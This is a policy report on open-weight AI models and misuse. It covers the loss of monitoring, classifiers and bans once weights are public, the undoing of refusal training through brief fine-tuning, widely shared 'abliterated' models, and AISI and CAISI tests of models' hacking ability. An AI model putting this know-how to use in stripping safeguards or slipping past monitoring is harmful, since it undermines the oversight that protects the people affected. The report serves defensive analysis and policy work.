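# Keeping defenders ahead of malicious AI users when strong open-weight models are available, and what safeguards cost

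## Open-weight models, misuse and the defender's head start

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its learned parameters, so anyone can download, run and change it. People can use a closed-weight model only through interfaces its developer controls, such as a chat website or a paid connection for programmers, so the developer can watch how customers use it and turn some of them away. A developer that publishes its model gives up that control. This matters for security because the most capable models can now find flaws in software and give practical help with laboratory biology, and both abilities are useful to people who want to do harm. In recent years closed models have usually reached each new level of ability first, with open-weight models some months behind. Defenders (the people who maintain software, run networks or protect public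 health) can use those months to prepare.

### What a developer publishes

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. A language model converts text into numbers, performs a very long series of multiplications and additions on them, and converts the result back into text. The weights are the values it multiplies by, and they determine how it responds to any input. Training takes enormous resources, but running the finished model takes far less, so anyone with a copy of the weights gets the result of the training without having to repeat it. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes. It is too large to run on an ordinary laptop, but someone who can rent servers can run it.

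People often call open-weight models "open-source", which is usually wrong. Outsiders can inspect and rebuild the whole of an open-source program. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code, so nobody outside the company could recreate the model. This hardly matters for misuse, because an attacker who can download and alter the weights doesn't need to reproduce the training.

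Licences do little to prevent misuse of open-weight models. A developer can prohibit certain uses in the licence, but it has few ways to enforce this. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

Developers often release a model in two steps, first as a hosted service and later as downloadable weights. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own services and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the full weights by 4 November 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were available on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3 in August, when it planned to hold the weights back for two weeks after launch for additional safety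 evaluation (TechNode, 2026). Until its weights are available, such a model is closed for the purposes of this report. Its "release date" can mean either the day the service launched or the day the weights were published.

### Which safeguards survive publication

A safeguard is any measure that makes a model harder to misuse. Many safeguards work only while the developer controls access to the model:

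- Monitoring. The developer examines how people use the model and looks for signs of misuse, including patterns that no single request would reveal.
- Classifiers. These are separate models that read requests or answers and flag the ones that look dangerous, so that the service can block them.
- Bans and access checks. The developer can close an abusive account, or ask for proof of identity or profession before opening one.
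- Withdrawal. The developer can switch the model off, for some users or for everyone.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. According to the study, monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, so a developer cannot apply them universally once the weights are public. The developer receives no data from someone who runs the model on a private machine and has no account to close.

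In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from its Mythos models under export controls (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Anthropic also suspended access to a related model, Claude Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic was able to withdraw access as ordered, but no government could have recalled the weights of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published within days of the order.

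Other safeguards are part of the weights themselves. The most common is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. It is easy to undo, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model (continue its training on a small set of new examples) until it stops refusing. Researchers have tried to make models resist this. In a December 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper, who works on AI safeguards, said that the best techniques applied late in training withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most. A step is one small adjustment of the weights, so this is very little work for an attacker.

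Removing dangerous material from the training data works better, because an attacker then has to teach the model the subject instead of unlocking what it already knows. Casper describes an experiment in which filtering out information about biological hazards improved resistance to tampering about tenfold over earlier methods, though he calls it a proof of concept and warns that filtering is hard to do accurately at scale. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot tried something similar, cutting hacking data before it published the model. Even so, AISI met no refusals when it gave the model cyber tasks, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

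### Why nobody can undo a release

A developer that regrets releasing a model's weights can delete its own copy, but it can't delete the copies other people have downloaded, and any of those people can pass theirs on. Publishing a safer version later doesn't help much either, because the old version still works.

This makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose a developer discovers, a month after launch, that its model is better at some dangerous task than its tests suggested. If the model is closed, the developer can add a classifier or restrict the feature that same week, but if the weights are public, it can do little more than issue a warning, because it can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

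One competent person can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result, so other attackers don't have to do it themselves. Casper suggests searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated", slang for a model with its refusals removed. In late 2025 the search returned about 7,000 models.

Closed models are vulnerable too. In testing up to October 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found ways around the safeguards of every system it examined, although the best-protected models took far more work. Keeping the weights private can also fail. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis from spring 2026, notes that at least one group had already gained unauthorised access to a restricted Anthropic model through one of the company's vendors. But the developer of a closed model can respond by repairing the safeguard or shutting off the intruder's access.

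### The same skill for attack and defence

A technology is dual-use if the same capability serves both harmless and harmful ends. Software security is the clearest case. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone could use to make a system do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is working code that uses the flaw in this way, and a patch is a change that removes it. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the program's developers don't yet know about and so have had no time to fix.

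In April 2026 Anthropic described what its then-unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found in widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security that is used to run firewalls and other critical systems. An attacker could have crashed any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic reported the flaw to the maintainers, who patched it. A criminal using the model to run the same search would have found the same flaw, but would not have told the maintainers.

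Turning a vulnerability into an attack requires an exploit, and writing one has traditionally taken scarce expertise and a lot of time. Just Security reports that attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities, and the effort required is presumably one reason. Anthropic's biggest worry about Mythos Preview was the jump in its ability to write exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an exploit and then join those blocks into a complete attack. Writing exploits also has legitimate uses. Companies pay specialists to test their systems by breaking into them, and a working exploit is a good way to prove that a flaw is serious.

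Recent experience suggests that it is hard to build a model that programs well but hacks badly, so a developer that sets out to make a better programming assistant may also get a better hacking tool. Anthropic attributes the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview to its general skill at coding and reasoning. Z.ai similarly reports on *GLM-5.3*, its page for the downloadable model, that as it scaled up the later stages of training, "cyber capability developed faster than we expected".

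Defenders also have to complete one more step than attackers do, because a patch protects only the machines it is installed on. According to Just Security, patches are usually installed weeks to months after their release.

In biology, too, the same help from AI can serve vaccine researchers and people trying to make a pathogen. A current model can write a good laboratory protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, in seconds, while an expert takes several hours. AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol for viral recovery, the production of live virus from its genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI also found that models were up to 90 percent better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot experiments.

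These results measure whether people can write a feasible protocol, not whether they can make a virus. AISI scored the protocols against a rubric and confirmed only some of them in a real laboratory. Biology also differs from software, where finding a flaw is most of the way to fixing it. Just Security makes this point about early access for defenders, which suits cyber risks unusually well and may not suit others.

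### What open weights are good for

Publishing the weights of a capable model has considerable benefits, which have to be weighed against the risk of misuse. A hospital or a law firm can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so confidential records never need to leave the building. An engineer can adapt the model to a narrow task. A business that builds a product on it knows that the model will behave the same way next year, because no supplier can change or discontinue it.

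Cost is another attraction, since users pay only for the computation. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, going by the developers' advertised prices; what a user really pays for an open-weight model depends on who runs it. (The saving is available to attackers too.)

Some safety research also depends on open weights, because it requires looking inside a model or altering it, which outsiders can't do through a chat window. AISI staff use open weights for this. Casper, whose talk is mostly about the dangers, thinks the benefits of open-weight models are hard to overstate, both for safety research and because the models spread power and influence more widely.

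That last benefit looked rather abstract until June 2026, when foreign users of Anthropic's restricted models learned that a decision in Washington could end their access. European governments had already been complaining, Just Security reports, that a private American company was making decisions so important to their national security. A downloaded model avoids both problems because no company or government can withdraw it, though that permanence also makes open weights dangerous when malicious users have them.

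The monetary value of these benefits is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of open-weight models, so they drew on related fields, including an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2 percent to national economies in the long run. This loose analogy gives a reason to expect large benefits but doesn't measure them.

### The head start

A dangerous capability usually appears first in a closed model at the frontier, which is the highest level any model has reached at that date. The developer can give selected defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in a programme called Project Glasswing. The open-weight lag is the time it takes for an open-weight model to catch up, which AISI put at four to seven months for cyber capabilities in July 2026. Defenders also need time to protect whatever the capability threatens, called the adaptation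 time: they have to find the flaws, write the patches and get people to install them. If they finish within the lag, they have a defensive advantage, meaning that they can close weaknesses before malicious actors can exploit them. If they don't, attackers get the capability without safeguards while defenders are still working. Meanwhile, the closed model's safeguards block some legitimate requests and use computation, and these drawbacks become harder to justify once anyone can download an equivalent model without them.

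The main dates in 2026 were these:

- 7 April: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.
- 16 June: Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, three days after Willison records its launch to subscribers.
- August: Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, as TechNode reported.
- November: Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which TechNode reported on the 5th.
- 8 December: AISI published its comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June.

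## Why a temporary lead is worth having, and when it is not

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, gives one reason to hold back a dangerous capability even if it will reach everyone within months of its first appearance: people can use the delay to prepare. She calls the time open-weight models take to catch up an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people already know what malicious users will soon be able to do.

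### The argument in steps

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will make some very harmful attacks easier, such as shutting down a power grid or engineering a dangerous virus, and society can't yet reliably stop them.
2. The capabilities that matter appear first in a few expensive closed-weight models.
3. Reproducing them then becomes cheaper, until almost anyone can afford to.
4. Only very intrusive controls could hold back the spread for long, and they would probably fail as well.
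5. Before the capabilities spread, people can take measures that will make them less harmful.

If all this is right, governments and developers should expect the spread, delay it where delay is cheap, and use the time to prepare.

Toner agrees with people who want to keep such models out of circulation indefinitely that the models are dangerous, but she thinks their goal is impossible. A policy on the most advanced models at any given time has to cover only the few companies that can build them. Preventing misuse, however, means controlling a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, and the number of people who can reach a fixed capability keeps growing. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of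 land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She suggests lengthening the buffer at both ends. Developers can delay when a capability becomes widely available, for instance by waiting to publish weights. Researchers can warn earlier by testing how much current models help people with dangerous tasks. Earlier warning is the less burdensome option where it works, because it takes nothing away from ordinary users.

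*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) discusses what people should do with the time a temporary lead gives them. It describes a chain of events in which someone develops a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the attack succeeds, and wider damage follows. Refusal training and restricted access act on the first two steps. Adaptation, which comes in three kinds, is everything that reduces the damage once the capability has spread. The paper's main example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails (fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient) to the staff of an arms manufacturer.

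- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find.
- Defence makes the attack less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff to spot such emails and let only a few of them open the most sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage after an attack has succeeded. The company can keep some false documents on its servers, so that whoever buys the stolen files can't rely on them.

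Very little of this requires AI. Toner makes the same point about her own list, which includes stockpiles of protective equipment and plans for recovering from a large cyberattack. (She adds that she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity, and offers the list as a sketch.)

### Why copying gets cheaper

Past examples support the claim that reproduction gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) lists several. Training a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The computing needed to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the result for a tenth of the price.

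Costs fall for two reasons. The computation that AI chips deliver per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for the same result, which in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Pilz and colleagues write performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where f_h converts the money invested, i, into computation and f_a converts computation into performance, so the two gains multiply. At these rates, the cost of a fixed level of performance halves about every six and a half months, a 160-fold fall in four years. The ImageNet figures show a fall of about 200-fold, so the two trends account for most of it.

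These improvements make the same performance cheaper, so more people can reach it. They also let the same money buy better performance, so the biggest spenders get better models than before. Large developers can therefore stay ahead while their older capabilities spread to everyone else. Their advantage shrinks if performance approaches a ceiling where more spending adds little.

Anyone who downloads published weights, or steals private ones, avoids even this falling cost. The open-weight lag therefore depends on both the price of computing and what a few companies decide to publish.

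*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, assumes that each actor compares what a capability is worth to it with what it would cost to acquire. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth having, and a government trying to keep it from most of them has more people to watch. Controls can therefore weaken even when nobody changes the policy.

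Export controls and rules on cloud computing raise the cost again. According to Sytsma, they mainly affect actors for whom the capability was only just worth the price, and they delay its spread rather than contain it permanently. A government can extend the delay by choosing enforcement methods that don't become much more expensive as the number of actors grows. Sytsma recommends using the time to control the other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA for a biological weapon, since these may stay scarce after the models have become common.

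### How much a lead is worth

A simple formula shows how the lag and the speed of defence interact. Suppose a capability appears in a closed model at month 0. Defenders get access after d months and an open-weight model catches up after L months, so defenders have L − d months to themselves. Suppose also that defenders protect the same proportion of the remaining systems every month. When the open-weight model arrives, the share of systems still exposed is

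exp(−(L − d)/τ)

where τ (tau) is the time constant, the number of months it takes for the exposed share to fall to about 37 percent of its starting value. A small τ means fast defenders.

| Lag (L), months | Defenders' access (d), months | Time constant (τ), months | Share still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 19% |
| 6 | 1 | 12 | 66% |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 37% |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 37% |

The numbers are illustrative. The values of τ are assumptions, but the lags are realistic. AISI puts the lag for cyber capabilities at four to seven months. That is longer than the 93 days that *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives for Kimi K3.1 Pro's general ability, and it overlaps with the six to seven months in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

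The last two rows show the same result because a month of earlier access is worth exactly as much as a month of extra lag. This is useful because a developer can decide when defenders get access but has little influence over when its competitors catch up.

Slow defenders need far more time than recent lags have given them. Cutting the exposed share to 5 percent takes about three time constants (τ), which is nine months if τ is 3 months and three years if τ is 12 months. A short lead still helps them. If attackers and defenders got the capability on the same day, the average system would be exposed for τ months. A five-month head start reduces this from 3 months to about 0.6 for the fast defenders, and from 12 months to about 7.9 for the slow ones. The slow defenders avoid more months of exposure, but they remain exposed for much longer.

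The formula leaves out a lot. Some systems never get a patch, and if these make up 10 percent of the total, the 19 percent in the first row becomes 27 percent. It counts every system equally, whether the system runs a hospital or a games website. An exposed system may never be attacked. Publishing a patch can also show attackers where the flaw was, so defensive work may create some danger until everyone has installed the fix.

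A more serious omission is that some attackers won't wait for an open-weight model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) considers state agencies and criminal groups that look for a substitute by stealing weights, buying access through intermediaries or using a foreign model, and that find one at a random time. Early access protects defenders only if they finish deploying their protection before these attackers find a substitute and before the public release.

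Commey assumes that such attackers need 1.05 years on average. Adding that assumption reduces the chance that a given defender finishes in time from 81 percent to about 71 percent in the first row of the table, and from 34 percent to about 29 percent for the slow defenders in the second row. On these numbers, the speed of defence matters much more than the leak.

### What has to be true first

A lead is useful only under three conditions, none of which is guaranteed: people see the capability in a closed model before it spreads, defenders act on what they see, and a workable defence exists.

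Large developers usually reach new capabilities first, but they don't always notice. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous abilities may be discovered only after a model is widely available. Others may never require a large model. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, used about a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-3. A small specialised model with dangerous biological abilities could become public without any warning from an earlier closed model. Toner adds that a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, with no lag in which defenders could prepare.

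Defenders may also see the danger and do nothing. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which a society identifies a risk, works out possible responses, then carries them out and checks whether they worked. They think the last stage often fails because the right people haven't heard about the problem, lack the money or staff to respond, or need cooperation from other countries. Britain eventually reduced smoking and road deaths, but measures against smoking came decades after its harms were widely understood. DARPA and ARPA-H, two US government research agencies, set a better precedent in this field by paying for work on hardening infrastructure before AI tools for finding flaws became common.

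Whether a workable defence exists depends mostly on the subject, and software and biology are very different here.

### Why software and biology differ

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether a single balance is worth defining even for cyber conflict, because people use the phrase for several outcomes, including how much damage an attack does and how hard it is to carry out. It is easier to ask what happens when both sides get better at finding flaws.

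Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, built a simple model of this. A system contains N flaws. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender effort D, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The two sides search independently, so they find different flaws at first. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, and the expected number of these is

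min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N

The number of flaws an attacker can use is, on average, the number it finds multiplied by the proportion the defender has missed. In a system with ten flaws, if each side finds two, the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws on average. If each finds five, the number rises to 2.5. At eight each it falls back to 1.6, and at ten it is zero because the defender has found every flaw. Better tools for both sides therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

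A lead lets defenders get through the dangerous period early, by finding flaws before attackers start looking. If defenders have already found eight of the ten flaws when the attacker starts, an attacker who finds five can expect to use only one of them. If both sides had found five, the attacker could expect to use 2.5.

The model assumes that programmers add no new flaws and that defenders fix every flaw they find. Both assumptions make the defence look stronger than it would be in practice. But Garfinkel and Dafoe also show that defenders do better when they and attackers tend to find the same flaws, as they may if they use similar tools. Their shorter article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's suggestion that programmers might eventually find and patch every flaw in a piece of software.

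That could be expensive. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, warns that the best AI tools may use so much computation that defenders can't afford to run them on every system, while an attacker can pick one part to concentrate on. It may also take a while. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) expects the surge in reported vulnerabilities that people called "Black October" to level off only slowly.

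Software still has an unusual advantage because defenders can often fix a problem completely. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing potentially harmful research helps defenders more than attackers. Their answer depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it, as well as how many people will work on a solution, whether one exists, and how hard it is to distribute. Software does well by these criteria because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and many machines install it automatically.

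One of their counterexamples dates from 2003, when a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in every building, so publishing the method did little for the people with the locks. Viruses are another counterexample, because there may be no remedy to distribute. Scientists know a great deal about HIV but have never produced a vaccine for it. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

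A lead in biology is therefore worth having for the warning it gives, since early access to a model won't let defenders "patch" the human population. Governments can use the time to make DNA suppliers screen their orders, improve disease monitoring and prepare to manufacture vaccines quickly. Most of this doesn't depend on knowing which pathogen an attacker will choose, but it takes a long time, so τ in the formula is large and a six-month lag achieves little. If no adequate defence is in sight, a temporary lead is the wrong goal. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should prepare ways to restrict such capabilities before they spread.

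### Where the argument is weakest

New capabilities may arrive before defenders have dealt with the old ones. If τ is 12 months and a new capability appears every four months, 72 percent of systems will still lack protection against the previous one when the next arrives. The real figure could be higher, since the same overworked people have to deal with both. Toner concedes much of this. She writes "I don't particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, during economic and political upheaval.

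The best argument for a temporary lead is that some preparation lasts. A company that learns to install patches in days instead of months reduces its τ for every later flaw too. When the lead ends, frontier developers also have newer models, which defenders can use against attacks made with older ones. This argument is fairly convincing for ordinary software flaws, but much less so for threats that each need their own defence.

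Early access for a few firms also leaves everyone else exposed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that attackers lack the capacity to exploit every vulnerability. Many small organisations have presumably escaped attack for that reason, and AI could give attackers the capacity to reach them. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that restriction is a mistake altogether. He wants closed models with strong cyber abilities to be widely available, with monitoring to catch abuse, on the grounds that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack.

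According to Commey, restriction gives sophisticated attackers more access over time than ordinary defenders exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster. In his baseline, attackers take 1.05 years on average and defenders take 1.43. But Commey doesn't conclude that developers should publish. A sophisticated attacker gains little from a release if he would soon have had the capability anyway, whereas an opportunistic attacker with no other source gains nearly all of the capability. A lead mostly holds back these less capable attackers, and there may be many of them.

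Software also allows a few defenders to protect many others. When the maintainers of a widely used program fix a flaw, every user can install the fix, even those who have never heard of the model that found the flaw. But these fixes don't protect a small company from flaws in its own software or from badly configured servers. Who should get access first is disputed, but the case for a small group is strongest when its members maintain widely used code.

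Defenders may also waste the time. An unused lead postpones the harm without reducing it, and legitimate users go without the capability in the meantime. Defenders' need for time is a weak justification for a restriction if they never start work. A better one is that governments and developers can monitor how defenders use the time. Another month has some value if important systems are getting safer each month. Otherwise, a longer delay probably won't help, and effort should go into finding out what is stopping the work.

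Finally, a restriction that begins as a brief delay may become much more intrusive. As algorithms improve, people can train a given capability on less hardware, and *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that governments may then have to monitor smaller computing clusters. Bernardi and colleagues think that controls on a fixed capability could someday reach individual citizens, which they call impractical and undesirable. Toner answers that postponing a release is a much smaller step than policing everyone who owns a powerful computer, and that advocates of control should say plainly which they want. Governments have shown some restraint so far. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

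Her answer works when defenders can finish their preparations, because the restriction is then no longer needed. With a pathogen that nobody can vaccinate against, that point may never come. Each extension of the restriction would look as reasonable as the last, while the controls needed to enforce it applied to more and more people.

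## Measuring how far open-weight models lag

Estimates from 2026 of how far open-weight models lag range from about two to seven months. Most of that spread comes from differences in what the testers measured and how they counted the time, and fairly little comes from disagreement about the models.

### How to compute it

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Fix a set of tasks.
2. Give open and closed models those tasks under the same conditions, with the same number of attempts and the same computing budget.
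3. Find the earliest closed model that did at least as well as the open one.
4. Count the time between the two release dates.

Raschka measures the lag in general ability with a published index that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The lag is 93 days if counted to 3 December, when Raschka published his comparison.

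An open-weight model's lag behind closed models can be measured at its release or on a later date, and both numbers are correct. The lag at release is the time during which only closed models had the capability, so it is the number to use when working out how much time defenders will get. The lag on a later date is the current age of the closed models that the best open-weight model matches, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

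The lag varies by developer. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. Ergo came out four weeks after Kimi K3.1 Pro and scored lower, so it didn't improve on the best open-weight model an attacker could already download.

### AISI's tests of July 2026

AISI's July study, the source of the four-to-seven-month estimate, compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

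AISI began with 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as cryptography or finding flaws in software. Eighteen are pitched at someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 at an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 at a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight at an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). AISI compared the models' average success rates. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models from four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

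AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it came out.

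The lower end of AISI's estimate therefore comes from the narrow tasks and the upper end from the ranges. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because the next step was too hard or because it lost track of a long plan. But the ranges test something closer to what a criminal would want from a model, so the seven-month figure deserves some attention too.

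Models given the same token budget can cost very different amounts to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28. An attacker could buy about 71 full runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help only if DeepSeek sometimes succeeds, because retrying won't get it past a step it can never do.

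### The December comparison

At the end of July, the best open-weight models were still well behind the closed models that had made a large jump in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten runs, while the best closed models completed it six or seven times.

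AISI had warned in July that its estimate couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump, but by December one had. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes how AISI built three new ranges with stronger defences and used them to compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June. Both models used the same agent software (the program that lets a model run commands and see the results), and AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards so that they wouldn't lower its score.

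| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: a small company network with antivirus software on every machine | 3 of 10 runs complete; step 20 of 23 on average | 2 of 10 runs complete; step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced: the same kind of network, but the model starts outside it | 1 of 10 runs complete | None complete; step 21 of 23 at best |
| Zero Energy: a well-secured network with no known way in | None of 12 | None of 12 |

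By then, the leading closed models had improved. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into Zero Energy in every run they completed.

Faisal estimates that Kimi lags by about four and a half months, which is consistent with counting to its launch as a hosted service on 23 October. Counting to the day its weights were published adds 12 days. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July while open-weight models have become more capable.

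Ten runs are too few to distinguish two similar models. A model with a true success rate of 50 percent would still succeed three or fewer times in ten runs about 17 percent of the time. Twelve failures on Zero Energy also don't prove that Kimi K3.1 Pro can't do it, because a model with a one-in-five chance of success would fail 12 times in a row about 7 percent of the time. The two models' averages over many steps are very close, which is better evidence that they are comparable.

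A successful Kimi run cost about $42, but an attacker would also have to pay for failed runs. If those cost the same, one success would cost about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. Either sum is trivial for a criminal group. The group would probably worry more about being caught during the failed attempts, but the ranges imposed no penalty for setting off alarms.

The gap in ability can also widen while the lag in months stays the same. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures cyber tasks by how long they take a human expert. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task the best models complete 80 percent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means that frontier models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight model can. Claude Mythos Preview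 and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by a wide margin, so each month of lag probably represents a larger difference in capability now than it did in 2025. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the December 2026 closed frontier during 2027.

### American tests and the exploit scores

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which used different tests from AISI's, rated GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber. This implies the same lag of about four months that AISI found. In overall ability, which includes software engineering, science and mathematics, GLM-5.2 was closest to GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, about six months before GLM-5.2.

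CAISI combines results from several benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On its scale, 400 more points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher would solve it about 91 percent of the time. The method lets CAISI compare models tested on slightly different sets of benchmarks, but the estimates are less reliable with fewer benchmarks, and CAISI's rating of Kimi K3 is based on only one.

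That benchmark is ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each model gets a known flaw and tries to build an exploit for it. Its score is the share of possible milestones it reaches, from triggering the flaw to taking full control.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Who reported it |
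|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78.0% | Z.ai |

In the Z.ai figures, which come from a news report by Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 scores just below Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so the lag comes to a little under five months. The remaining 2.8-point difference is hardly larger than the one between GLM-5.2's two scores, so it could easily come from the test set-up.

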